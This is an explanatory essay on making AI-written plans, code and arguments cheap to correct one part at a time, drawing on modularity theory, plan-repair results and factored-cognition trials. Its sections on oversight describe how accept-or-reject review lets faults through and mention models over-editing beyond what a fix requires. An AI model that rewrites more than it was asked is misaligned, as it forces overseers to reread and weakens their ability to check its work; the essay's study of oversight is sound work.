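# Designing AI plans, code and arguments so that people can correct one part cheaply

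## What cheap correction means and what it requires

People use large language models to write plans, computer programs and arguments. The output is often right except for one part. Cheap correction means that a person can fix that part and keep the rest. Product designers know this idea well. Microsoft's *Guideline 9*, which advises makers of AI products, gives the example of a navigation app whose user should be able to edit part of a route to avoid construction. Plans, programs and arguments are harder to correct this way because their parts depend on one another.

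Suppose a firm with offices in Germany and the United States asks an AI system for a yearly sales report in dollars. The system writes a ten-step plan, carries it out, and delivers the plan with a twenty-page report. The steps are (1) collect the sales records, (2) remove duplicates, (3) convert euros to dollars, (4) add up revenue by month, (5) compare it with last year, (6) count customers by region, (7) draw a revenue chart, (8) list late deliveries, (9) write a summary, and (10) lay out the pages. Step 3 uses a rate of 1.18 dollars to the euro instead of the correct 1.08. This is the only mistake.

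The manager reads in the summary that German revenue grew by 9 percent, but she knows the German office sold about as much as it did the year before. She traces the figure back through the comparison and the monthly totals to the wrong exchange rate in step 3, which takes six minutes. Typing in the correct rate, 1.08, takes one more. She then spends five minutes rerunning steps 4, 5 and 7 and rewriting the sentences that quote German revenue, and three checking the result by working out one month by hand and reading the new sentences. She leaves the pages on customer counts and late deliveries alone because they don't depend on the exchange rate.

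### The four parts of correction cost

Her fifteen minutes are the correction cost, which is the effort needed to find a fault (F), change the faulty part (E), update the parts that depend on it (P), and recheck the result (R).

correction cost = F + E + P + R = 6 + 1 + 5 + 3 = 15 minutes

The division has a precedent in software engineering. Yau (1984), in *Methodology for Software Maintenance*, listed the tasks of someone who modifies a working program: determine which parts must change, change them, analyse the consequences, and retest. He used the term "ripple effect" for the consequences that spread to other parts of the program. His programmers usually started from a user's request for a new feature, so they knew there was something to look for, but a reader of AI output often does not. Even a visible failure can mislead the reader, because the fault may be in a different step from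 the one where the failure appears. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026), which describes a method for repairing the plans of AI agents, also mentions this difficulty.

The manager could instead have sent the system a comment ("the euro rate should be 1.08") and asked for a new report. This is global regeneration, in which the model rewrites the whole output in response to a comment. Writing the comment and waiting might take two minutes. Rereading the twenty pages takes another thirty, and she has to reread them all because any page may have changed. With the six minutes she spent finding the error, the total is 38 minutes.

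Whether it is better for her to make the repair herself depends on how the system built the report. Suppose the plan had no conversion step, and the system had put 1.18 separately into every monthly total, chart and sentence that needed it. The table compares the two versions, using illustrative times in minutes.

| Effort | Rate stands once, in step 3 | Rate repeated wherever a figure needs it |
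|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault | 6 | 10 |
| Changing the faulty part | 1 | 6 |
| Carrying the change through | 5 | 16 |
| Rechecking | 3 | 20 |
| Correction cost | 15 | 52 |
| Finding, regenerating and rereading everything | 38 | 42 |

In the second version, a sensible manager gives up on repair and asks for a new report. Finding the fault takes the same time either way, so repair is faster when E + P + R is less than the time for regenerating plus the time for rereading. A vaguer comment, such as "German revenue looks too high", would save her some time finding the fault but leave her less sure that the new report had fixed the right thing. Faster models reduce only the time for regenerating. She would still have to reread the report, which took thirty of the thirty-two minutes.

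### Divided output and restrained revision

Two properties reduce the work of correction, and discussions of the subject often treat them as one. The first is that the output is well divided, so a person can make a local edit (change one part and leave the others as they were) without breaking anything. The second is that the model is restrained in a targeted revision, when someone asks it to correct a selected part. If the manager selects step 3 and asks the model to correct the rate, a restrained model changes only the rate and whatever follows from it. An unrestrained model might also reword step 6, so that the report counts orders instead of customers, and replace the bar chart with a line chart. The new report may be no worse, but the manager has to reread all of it to know that.

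Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, call this habit over-editing and define it, for code, as rewriting more than a bug fix requires. What the fix requires also sets a minimum. If a model corrected the rate in step 3 but left the old totals in step 4, its edit would be too small.

Either property can exist without the other. Dividing a plan neatly helps little if the model rewrites all ten steps whenever it gets a comment. A restrained model can do little for the report where 1.18 appears in dozens of places, because even the smallest adequate repair is large. Researchers also measure the two properties differently. They assess divided output by its structure, for instance by its propagation cost, which is the average share of a system's parts that a change to one part can reach. They assess restrained revision by comparing the text before and after.

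An output with an edit button can still be poorly divided. Microsoft's *Pattern 9B*, a design pattern for the guideline on correction, calls for designers to let the user edit every part of the AI system's output. An ordinary text box does that, and it makes E small, but it doesn't help the user with P or R.

### What a part is

A module is a part that a person can change without knowing how the others work inside. Its interface is what it takes in and gives out, and other modules rely only on that interface. A dependency means that one part relies on another, so changing the second may force a change to the first. In the manager's plan, step 3 takes in sales in euros and gives out sales in dollars. Step 4 depends on step 3, but step 6 does not.

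In a plan, a part is a step or a group of steps that serve one subgoal. *Plan-and-Patch* gives every step and subgoal an identifier, so that software can cut out one region and have the model rewrite it without changing the surrounding text. *Plover* (2026), which describes a system for steering agents that operate software through its screens, distinguishes between a local edit to one step, a patch to a short run of steps, and a full replan. Correcting a plan is more complicated once people or agents have started to carry it out. *Plover* treats steps the agent has already executed as fixed and allows changes only to the steps still ahead. If the manager had read the plan before the system ran it, she could have corrected the wrong rate with a minute of typing, and there would have been no totals to update. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), a case study of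 one large software change, similarly finds that fixing a defect takes a paragraph while it is still in the written specification, but a set of interdependent code changes once the code exists.

In a program, a part may be a function (a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result), a file, or a larger component. If one function supplies the exchange rate and all other code calls it, a wrong rate can be fixed in one line. By contrast, Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, collected project experiences from his students' term papers, including one in which the design had no modules, so the team found it easier to write a new program than to correct the old one. This is an example of the right-hand column of the table, with people rather than an AI regenerating the work.

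An argument has parts too, but they are hard to see in ordinary prose. Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, proposed that mathematicians number the steps of a proof and list under each step the earlier facts it relies on. His example is a short textbook proof that a function with a positive derivative is increasing. In the numbered version, step 4 follows "By 2 and 3", and the conclusion uses step 4. A reader who finds a fault in step 3 can see that it puts step 4 and the conclusion in doubt, but not step 2. The textbook's prose marks the same link with a "so", and the reader has to work out what it refers to.

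Parts of this kind also make rechecking cheaper. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents check the proofs in statistics papers with the proof-checking program Lean. After one false lemma (an auxiliary result inside a proof) was corrected, the system had to recheck only that lemma, which took 17 minutes and cost about five dollars. But when three research papers were revised, rechecking cost between 23 and 86 percent as much as the first check, depending on how much the correction changed. The wish to check parts separately also motivates factored cognition, the proposal to divide a hard reasoning task into small, mostly independent tasks.

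### Accepting or rejecting the whole

Making an AI's work easy to correct can save a manager half an hour, but it matters more for oversight, the means by which people keep AI systems doing what they want. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a "human in the loop" as someone who keeps the power to decide by reviewing and approving actions before the system executes them. This approval is often a yes-or-no choice, and political economists have studied how such a choice affects the person making it.

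Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed referendums in which an official proposes a level of public spending and, if voters reject it, a fallback level applies that they may like even less. If a voter's ideal is 100, the fallback is 40, and she minds overspending as much as underspending, she will approve any proposal up to 160, since 160 is no further from her ideal than 40 is. With a fallback of 80, she would stop at 120. An official who wants to spend as much as possible therefore gains from a bad fallback, but only because voters cannot amend the proposal.

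A reviewer who can only accept or reject AI output is in the same position as the voter. Her alternative to accepting a flawed report is to get a new one, which in the invented case takes 32 minutes after she has found the fault, while a repair takes nine. If she would spend up to twenty minutes to avoid the trouble the wrong rate would cause, she fixes it when she can edit and lets it stand when she can only reject. Several such faults together might justify rejection, but the new version may have faults of its own. Faults can get through this way even if the model does not scheme like the budget-maximising official, because replacing the report takes more time than the reviewer would spend to avoid them.

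The analogy fails in one important respect. Romer and Rosenthal's voters know exactly what they are voting on, but a reviewer may miss errors, and she can repair only the ones she notices. *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how closely to check the result, with separate values for the effort of checking and of redoing the work. In the model, reducing the effort of redoing by a fifth hardly changed the quality of the work, because the saving applied only to errors the worker had already detected. That reduction is small compared with the one from 32 minutes to nine, which is more than two thirds, so the calculation does not settle what much easier repair would do. It is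 still a reason to count F as well as E and P.

Policy documents on AI agents address related properties. The companion report to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists interruptibility, legibility and human oversight among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Legibility is how easily a person can follow and check an output, so it directly affects how easily they can find errors and recheck the work. Interruptibility lets a person stop an agent, which is different from correcting its output.

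### Models, agents and the evidence

Much of the evidence comes from programming, where faults are easy to plant and tests can show whether a repair worked. A coding agent is a language model that reads, changes and tests code over many steps with little human input. It produces a patch, a set of changes to existing code. Programmers usually submit a patch for review as a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that colleagues can then comment on the changes line by line and run automatic tests before anyone merges the patch into the project. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents built on three Claude models, working without outside feedback, took 12 to 43 steps and spent 6 to 91 cents per change to a defective pull request. At these prices, the burden of regeneration is almost entirely the reader's time.

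Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standardised sets of scored tasks. Coding agents are often scored by their resolve rate, the share of tasks on which the final patch passes the task's tests. A patch can pass every test and still be very hard to change a week later.

The same gap can appear in training. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers refine it in a stage called post-training, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In one widely used form, the reward depends on an objective check, such as whether code passes its tests. A program in clean modules then earns the same reward as a tangled one that also passes. Developers who want modules or small edits have to find a way to reward those as well, and the model may then become worse at the task itself.

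The main questions are what makes it possible to fix one fault alone, whether developers can train models to produce output that allows this, and how much capability they give up by doing so. No single type of evidence answers all three. Theory can establish when a change must spread and when it need not, provided someone has listed the dependencies correctly. Experiments with people who edit plans or judge arguments measure human effort directly, but mostly on short tasks and with participants who did not have to live with the result. Studies of code review observe professionals at work, but large changes differ from small ones in more than size, so causes are hard to isolate. Benchmarks compare many models on identical tasks and usually leave out the human reader. Training experiments come closest to showing that developers can instil a habit on purpose, though their results may not extend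 beyond the models, tasks and rewards that the researchers chose.

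## Theory: when a change to one part stays in that part

The manager in the sales example could correct the exchange rate in one place because only step 3 contained it. Theories about why some systems allow this are much older than language models. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that complicated systems such as firms, living cells and books usually consist of parts within parts, and he used a story about two watchmakers to explain why.

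### Two watchmakers and a faulty safe

Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Tempus builds each watch in one go. When he puts an unfinished watch down to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the unit in his hands.

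Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts without a call, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 units for each watch, but he finishes any one of them without a call about 90 percent of the time. Simon estimated how many times longer Tempus takes:

(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99¹⁰ / 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 4,000

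The 1/111 accounts for the 111 units Hora completes for every one that Tempus completes. The 100/5 compares the parts each man loses in an interruption, and the last fraction compares how many attempts they need. The estimate is about twice too high under Simon's assumptions, because he counts five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, although nine attempts in ten succeed and use all ten parts. Tempus actually adds about 2.3 million parts per watch and Hora about 1,170. The ratio is therefore about 2,000, which would still put Tempus out of business.

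Simon's example of a safe is closer to the manager's situation than his watchmakers are, because she is correcting something that already exists. If the safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, a burglar who can only try whole combinations needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, he needs about 500, because he can test each dial separately and then leave it alone. A reader who can check each step of a plan separately has the same advantage over one who knows only that the final figure is wrong.

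Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions inside its parts are strong and those between the parts are weak but not negligible. His example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through, with good insulation between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in a few hours, while the rooms take days to reach the same temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run. Over the long run, the rooms affect each other only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next.

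Similarly, step 5 of the sales plan, the comparison with last year, uses the monthly totals from step 4 but not the individual sales behind them. A correction to the sales records that leaves those totals unchanged therefore has no effect beyond step 4.

The comparison doesn't extend to what "weak" means. Heat leaks slowly through a wall, but a wrong exchange rate passes from step 3 to step 4 at full strength, and a single false premise can overturn a conclusion. In a plan, a program or an argument, a change spreads less when the links between parts are few and carry little information. Simon himself thought his ideas might have relevance to other kinds of system, but added that "application would be too strong a term".

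### Hiding the decisions that may change

A designer still has to decide where to make the divisions. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) examines this question by dividing one small program in two ways. The program produces an index of lines of text. It makes further versions of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, then lists all the versions alphabetically, so a reader can find the line under any of its words. For example, "small local edits" is also listed as "local edits small" and "edits small local".

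Most programmers would divide this program into modules that follow the order of the work. One module reads the text, the next makes the shifted lines, the next sorts them, and the next prints them, while a fifth controls the others. All of them rely on the same tables in the computer's memory. Parnas's alternative adds a module for storing lines, and only this module contains the details of how the text is stored in memory. Another module that needs the third character of the second word in line 7 has to call a function in the storage module to get it. The shifting and sorting modules also hide how and when they do their work. Under this principle, which Parnas called information hiding, each module hides a design decision from the others, and its interface reveals as little as possible about it.

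He then listed five decisions that a programmer might later want to change and worked out which modules each change would affect.

| Decision to change | Program divided by order of work | Program divided by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Reading | Reading |
| Keeping all lines in memory at once | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing characters four to a memory unit | Every module | Line storage |
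| Keeping an index of the shifted lines, not the lines themselves | Shifting, sorting and printing | Shifting |
| Sorting the whole list in advance | At least sorting and printing | Sorting |

Parnas concluded that it is almost always a mistake to start dividing a program into parts from a flowchart of its steps. The manager's plan also follows the order of the work, and it was easy to correct only because just one step happened to use the exchange rate. Headings and sub-headings would not have guaranteed this, since, as Parnas pointed out, a program can have a clean hierarchy of levels and still expose its important decisions to every module.

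He also observed that the two versions of the indexing program could be identical once the computer had assembled them to run, and differ only in the form that people read and change. In that case, no one could distinguish them by running tests on the program.

Parnas warned that information hiding could make a program much slower, because the modules call one another constantly. He proposed a tool that would let people write modules separately and then insert their code directly wherever the program needed it. Programmers also have to guess which decisions will change. The five that Parnas lists are deliberate changes of design, such as a new input format, but a fault may be in something nobody thought of isolating, or in an interface that every module relies on. He found a mistake of this kind in his own design, where the interface of the shifting module fixed the order of the shifted lines.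 The other modules did not need to know that order, and fixing it ruled out some designs that he might have wanted later.

His evidence is a careful argument about a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two. He did not time anyone making the five changes, and he said his judgment that the second version was easier to understand was subjective.

### Viscosity

In 1989 Thomas Green, a psychologist who studied programming, proposed a set of "cognitive dimensions" for describing how a notation, such as a programming language or a musical score, helps or hinders the people who use it. One of them is viscosity, or resistance to change. A notation is viscous for a task if making one small change takes a lot of work.

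Green later distinguished two kinds of viscosity. Repetition viscosity means that one intended change requires many similar edits, as when the rate of 1.18 appears separately in every total and chart. Knock-on viscosity means that one edit breaks other things, which then need editing too, as when adding a section to a hand-numbered document makes the later numbers and cross-references wrong. Repetition adds mostly to the effort of changing the faulty part (E), and knock-on effects add mostly to the effort of carrying the change through (P).

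Parnas's remedy was to change how designers divide a program, but viscosity also depends on the editing tool. A find-and-replace command makes a repeated number much easier to change, and a word processor that numbers sections automatically removes the knock-on effect. Such tools can create other problems. A spreadsheet updates every total when someone changes the exchange rate, but the formulas linking the cells are out of sight, so that person may not notice that a total they wanted to keep has changed too. Green called these links hidden dependencies. The extra rechecking (R) they require may offset the reduction in E and P.

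Green meant the dimensions as a vocabulary for discussing designs. Designers can use them to decide what to look for, but not to predict how long a correction will take.

### Counting how far a change can travel

Propagation cost puts a number on part of this. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, used it to compare the Linux operating system with the Mozilla web browser. The analyst first records which parts depend directly on which others. She then counts every pair in which a change to one part could reach the other, whether directly or through parts in between, and counts each part as reaching itself. For a system of N parts:

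propagation cost = reachable pairs / N²

In a ten-step plan where each step uses the result of the one before, a change to step 1 can reach all ten steps, a change to step 2 can reach nine, and so on down to step 10, where a change reaches only that step. That makes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 reachable pairs out of 100. The propagation cost is therefore 55 percent, and a change can reach 5.5 steps on average.

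Suppose the ten steps instead form three separate branches of three, which all lead into one last step. A change to the first step of a branch can reach four steps (the three in its branch and the last step), a change to the second can reach three, and a change to the third can reach two. Each branch therefore contributes nine pairs, and the last step adds one for itself, for a total of 28. A change can now reach 2.8 steps on average, about half as many as in the chain.

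| Arrangement of the ten steps | Reachable pairs out of 100 | Average reach of a change | Longest reach of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 55 | 5.5 steps | 10 steps |
| Three branches that meet in a last step | 28 | 2.8 steps | 4 steps |
| One first step that feeds three branches | 28 | 2.8 steps | 10 steps |
| Three branches whose last step feeds back to the start of each | 100 | 10 steps | 10 steps |

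The two middle rows have the same propagation cost, but in the one where all three branches start from one step, a fault in that step can affect the whole plan. A designer would want to put as little as possible that is likely to be wrong in the shared step, or to check it before the other steps begin. The last row is the worst case because adding three links to the second arrangement turns it into a loop, where a change to any step can reach all the others.

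Propagation cost counts all the parts that a change could reach, which is usually more than it does reach. The page layout in step 10 of the sales plan depends indirectly on the exchange rate, but when a few figures changed, the manager did not have to lay out the pages again. The result also depends on which links the analyst chooses to count.

Mozilla's developers redesigned the browser in 1998 to make it more modular. MacCormack and colleagues calculated that its propagation cost fell from about 17 percent to about 3 percent. So developers can greatly reduce how far changes spread in a large existing program. The figures do not measure whether programmers spent less time on each correction afterwards.

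Counting only direct links can be misleading about how far a change could spread. *Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2014) compared an early version of Mozilla with a large commercial program. The two scored almost the same on a standard measure of direct links, 5.39 for Mozilla and 4.86 for the commercial program. But in Mozilla, 33 percent of the files belonged to a single group in which every file depended, directly or indirectly, on every other. The largest such group in the commercial program contained 3.5 percent of the files. A programmer who looked only at the files directly linked to the one she was editing would have seen little sign of this difference.

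### Repairing a plan or planning afresh

We can also ask how hard it is to work out a repair that keeps the rest of the work. Researchers have studied this most precisely in automated planning, a branch of AI that predates language models. A planning program receives a starting situation, a goal, and a list of possible actions with the conditions each one needs and the effects it has. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If the goal changes or something goes wrong, the program can plan again from scratch or modify its existing plan.

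Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that modifying a plan is, in the worst case, no easier than planning from scratch. In part of their argument, they suppose that a method could always modify a plan quickly when someone added one condition to the goal. A planner could then start with an empty plan and an empty goal, add the conditions one at a time, and modify the plan after each, quickly building a complete plan from scratch. So wherever planning from scratch is hard, no modification method can be quick in every case, even if it can discard any number of old steps.

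Keeping as much of the old plan as possible can make the problem harder still. Nebel and Koehler proved this with an abstract construction that works like this invented example. An office has a red and a blue copy of each of 30 files, and the old plan contains 60 steps, each of which shreds one copy. The new goal is to end up with at least one copy of every file and to satisfy a list of requests, such as "the red copy of file 1, the blue copy of file 4 or the red copy of file 9". A planner who starts afresh can shred nothing, which satisfies every request. A planner who must keep at least 30 of the old steps has to save exactly one copy of each file. There are 2³⁰ ways to do this, more than a billion, and the planner has to find one that satisfies every request. This is a form of the satisfiability problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. Nebel and Koehler showed that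 the difficulty can arise even when the new goal differs from the old one by a single condition.

They also timed two planning programs, one of them on tasks that involved stacking eight blocks. When the old and new tasks differed only in the number of blocks, modifying the old plan never took longer than making a new one, excluding the time spent matching old blocks to new ones. When the starting arrangements differed more, modification sometimes took over five times as long. Matching objects in the old plan to objects in the new task took up much of the total time. The manager doesn't need to do this matching, because she is correcting a plan for the same report.

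Fox, Gerevini and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Plan stability* (2006). They argued that stability, the share of a plan's steps that survive a revision, is valuable in itself. If eight of ten steps survive, stability is 80 percent. They extended an existing planner, LPG, to adapt old plans to new circumstances, and compared this with planning from scratch. The repaired plans kept more of the original, and the program could also produce them faster.

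Later work extended the comparison to hierarchical plans, in which a planner breaks a large task into smaller ones until it reaches single actions. SHOPFixer, a program that repairs such plans, records which earlier results each step relies on. When something unexpected happens during execution, it finds the first later step whose conditions no longer hold and replans the part of the hierarchy around that step. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) tested SHOPFixer against two other repair programs on three standard sets of planning problems. Rewrite, which builds a new plan around the actions already carried out without trying to preserve the remaining steps, was often the slowest. On small problems, a simple program that tried out repairs in simulation could beat more sophisticated ones.

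Zaidins and colleagues also found that the three programs use slightly different definitions of a repair. Suppose a task consists of actions a, b and c, and c becomes impossible after the agent has done a and b. SHOPFixer can switch to another recipe for the task, consisting of d, e and f, so the agent does a, b, d, e and f in total. Rewrite rejects this because no recipe for the task contains that whole sequence. Comparisons of repair methods therefore depend on what each method accepts as a valid repair.

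These findings do not contradict Nebel and Koehler's theorems. A worst-case theorem shows that some problems are hard for every method, while a benchmark measures how one program performs on a chosen set of problems. Most delays and breakdowns may leave most of a plan usable, and a program can use that without being fast on every problem. Repair programs also only need to find a plan that keeps many of the old steps, not the one that keeps the most. Nebel and Koehler expected that reusing plans would save time in some situations.

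They also distinguished two reasons for modifying a plan. A planner that reuses an old plan to save computing time needs to keep only as much of it as is convenient. But if people have already acted on the plan, or have commitments that depend on it, keeping the old steps may justify a longer search. The second reason applies to correction. In the sales example, regenerating the report took 2 minutes and rereading it took 30. If the model instead spent 5 minutes finding a smaller repair that left the manager only ten pages to reread, the total would fall from 32 minutes to 20.

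Stability is still a poor goal if a planner puts it above everything else. In the example with actions a to f, the agent has already spent effort on a and b, so it loses nothing by keeping them in the record. If it had not yet begun, a plan that kept a and b would score higher on stability than one that dropped them, but would include two pointless actions. Counting the steps that survive also gives every step equal weight, so a revised travel plan can score well by keeping nine steps out of ten, even if the one it changes is the date of a meeting that twenty people have arranged to attend.

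### Tasks that resist division

In some tasks, many parts depend on each other however a person or a model writes them down. For example, if a budget of 100,000 euros is fully allocated across ten items, raising any item by 3,000 euros forces a cut in another, and the person in charge of the item that was cut may then ask for a cut somewhere else. Putting each item under its own heading makes the budget easier to read but does not remove the shared limit. Baldwin and colleagues give a similar example from engineering, in which four components share a limited space, so enlarging one leaves less room for the others.

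A planner can loosen such links by leaving slack. If the budget includes a reserve of 5,000 euros, a rise of 3,000 euros in one item reduces only the reserve. In Simon's terms, the items now depend on each other only in aggregate, through the amount left in the reserve. But the office can't spend those 5,000 euros unless something goes wrong. Parnas's example involves a similar trade-off, because the program runs slower. In both cases the designer gives up something at the start to make later changes easier, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how often changes come.

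It is hard to know how many of the dependencies in a real system come from the task. Baldwin and colleagues examined 1,286 releases of 17 software applications and found that most had one dominant group of mutually dependent files. The size of this group varied widely even between programs that did the same job, so developers must have had some choice over it. Open, distributed organisations tended to produce smaller dominant groups of files than companies whose programmers worked in one place. However, the sample was not random, and the two kinds of organisation may have differed in other ways that affected the code.

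Simon noted that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, although they are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems. He suggested that systems made of stable parts have more time to develop, as Hora's watches did. But he also said that people may notice such systems because they can understand them, and overlook the others. The same bias could affect research on correction, because tightly connected arguments and timetables are awkward to use in experiments.

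The planning theorems also assume a complete list of each action's conditions and effects. Plans written in prose rarely come with one, and if a model supplies the list, it may leave out a dependency. We cannot work out from mathematics alone how often that happens, or whether a language model that revises one part of a plan will change the others. We also cannot work out whether a manager who sees a wrong figure for German revenue will trace it to the exchange rate or just correct the figure in the summary and leave step 3 as it is.

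## Theory and trials of judging reasoning one step at a time

The manager found the wrong exchange rate because she could read the whole report and already knew how the German office had done. When work is longer or more technical, there may be no single reader with the time or knowledge to do that. Factored cognition would divide such work into small tasks for different people. *Factored Cognition*, part of a tutorial by the nonprofit research group Ought, presents this as a way to supervise the separate steps of a language model's reasoning, which people can't do while those steps are hidden inside the model. If this works, one person can check the sales report's exchange rate without ever having seen the report, and another can check the addition.

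### A tree of questions

According to the manager's summary, German revenue had grown by 9 percent. The table uses invented figures to divide the question behind that claim into smaller questions.

| Question | First answer | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By how much did German revenue in dollars grow? (uses 2 and 3) | 9 percent | 0 percent |
| 2. What was it this year? (uses 4 and 5) | 11.8 million dollars | 10.8 million dollars |
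| 3. What was it last year? | 10.8 million dollars | 10.8 million dollars |
| 4. How much did the office sell this year, in euros? | 10 million euros | 10 million euros |
| 5. How many dollars is a euro worth? | 1.18 | 1.08 |

Questions 3, 4 and 5 are the leaves of the tree, and a person can look up the answer to each without knowing about the others. Someone who checks question 2 takes the answers to 4 and 5 as given and only multiplies. The correction is made at question 5, where the checker needs only a table of exchange rates. The answers to 2 and 1 then change by arithmetic, and nobody has to revise 3 or 4.

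A fault in how the question was divided is harder to correct. Suppose the German office took over the Austrian customers this year, so that the 10 million euros include sales that last year's figure left out. All five answers can be right while the comparison is misleading. None of the five checkers would notice, because the tree has no question about Austria.

The hypothesis behind factored cognition is that every question can be broken down into a tree whose leaves and steps a person can check one at a time. Barnes and Christiano were more cautious in *Debate update*, a 2020 report on AI safety experiments. They found it plausible that, for a substantial share of what an AI model knows, there is an argument that people can follow step by step, though it may be very long.

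Such a tree may exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, a tree with a single leaf would prove that a 617-digit product of two large primes has smaller factors. The leaf only has to contain the two primes, which a computer can quickly multiply to check the proof. But no publicly known method can find those primes in a reasonable time.

*AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course on AI safety, illustrates the search for a tree of smaller questions with a question about theoretical physics. A person who knows no physics fails to answer it in fifteen minutes. She then gets a hundred assistants with fifteen minutes each, and each assistant gets a hundred more. Whether these 10,101 people could answer the question depends largely on whether people who don't understand it can think of the right smaller questions. *AGISF Week 4* leaves this open. It notes that humanity reached the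 moon although no individual could have, but also that Garry Kasparov beat a large online team of amateurs at chess in 1999, even though strong players were helping the team coordinate. The moon landing is weak evidence for the fifteen-minute version, because the engineers had spent years learning their trades and knew what they were building.

### Film reviews, one step per judge

Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see only one step of an argument can together judge whether the argument is sound. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about the film that was either very probably true or very probably false, for example, that it took a progressive view of gender relations. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert supported it with several subclaims, and supported each subclaim with short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read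 the review, added quotations as evidence against each step.

The judges did not see the review. Some saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed.

They analysed 49 arguments with about four steps each. Judges who saw only the claims, with no argument at all, did no better than chance, guessing correctly for 20 of 51. With the arguments divided into steps, the best scoring rule that the researchers found gave these results:

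| | 24 true claims | 25 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 10 | 1 |
| Rejected | 14 | 24 |

The method caught nearly all the false claims but also rejected more than half of the true ones. A reader who relied on it to find faults would spend much of her time on arguments that had none. The researchers chose this rule after seeing the data. In effect, it takes the most sceptical judge's estimate for each step and requires it to exceed 23 percent. They also looked at a less extreme rule, which takes the estimate a quarter of the way up from the lowest and requires it to exceed 50 percent. That rule accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones, so it was right about 28 of the 49, compared with about 25 for rejecting everything.

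Whether the judges picked out particular steps matters more for correction. In the same quarter-way estimates, nine of the false claims had a step that scored below 25 percent, compared with one of the true claims. An editor could sensibly start with those steps. However, Ought scored whole arguments, so we don't know how often the step the judges doubted was the one that needed changing.

The judges disagreed widely about the same steps and tended to believe what they read. Nine false claims got through under the less extreme rule, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked a missing piece of evidence. One argument claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established only that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. In fact, the reviewer was pleased about the film's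 artistic treatment of history. A careful judge could have noticed the gap from that step alone, but the second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations from the review in reply.

In other cases, the step didn't contain enough information. One false claim held that a film was about high-school activists, based on quotations that called the people in the film "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this, such as a mention that one of them had finished college, was spread across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a judge saw about 200 characters of rebuttal. Some true claims were hard to support for a similar reason. A reviewer can convey that a film is good through a paragraph of description without saying so in any one sentence, and half of the 12 wrongly rejected claims depended on such indirect or ambiguous evidence.

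The arguments in this experiment were also unusually convenient, because the group's own staff wrote the claims and looked for ones that would suit a two-level tree. Even so, judges did not clearly do better on arguments with subclaims than on arguments that went straight from quotations to the main claim. Under the best rule for each type, they were right about 34 of 49 arguments with subclaims and 33 of 51 without. The experiment gives some evidence that strangers can judge a short argument from excerpts, but hardly any that dividing it further helps them.

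### Programming in relay

An earlier trial, which the same group helped to design, divided work by time. In the autumn of 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to solve mathematical puzzles that required some code. Each worked for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to a stranger who had not seen the work before. A single programmer would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. The volunteers solved four of the 40 puzzles they started, spending 48 hours in total.

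Forty-one people worked on one of the puzzles in turn, with at most ten minutes each and almost seven hours in total. They made real progress, but one line of their code contained a mistake that was still there when the last of them stopped. In the terms of correction cost, E was tiny because changing the line would have taken seconds, but F was larger than any one person's share of the time because finding the line meant understanding a long program. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and made the most progress when someone had left a small job that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

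This is a poor test of whether the puzzles could be divided. The players worked one after another, so each inherited everything the earlier players had done, whereas a tree would have given each player one question. They were also new to this way of working and spread thinly over forty puzzles, and nobody measured how long the same people took alone. A team that had practised for a year might have developed good ways to hand over work. Small trials with volunteers can show how division goes wrong, but when one fails we can't tell whether the task or the volunteers' inexperience caused the failure. Trials that succeed, as the one with film judges partly did, usually involve tasks so short that one person could have read everything.

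### Tracing a failure to one step

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, came closer to studying correction itself. They worked at the same nonprofit on Elicit, a research assistant that answers questions about scientific papers. In their procedure, one model chose the paragraph that seemed most relevant to the question, and a language model wrote an answer from it. The researchers ran the procedure on papers for which they had correct answers. Whenever it got one wrong, they opened a record of the intermediate results, found the step that had failed, changed it, and ran the procedure again.

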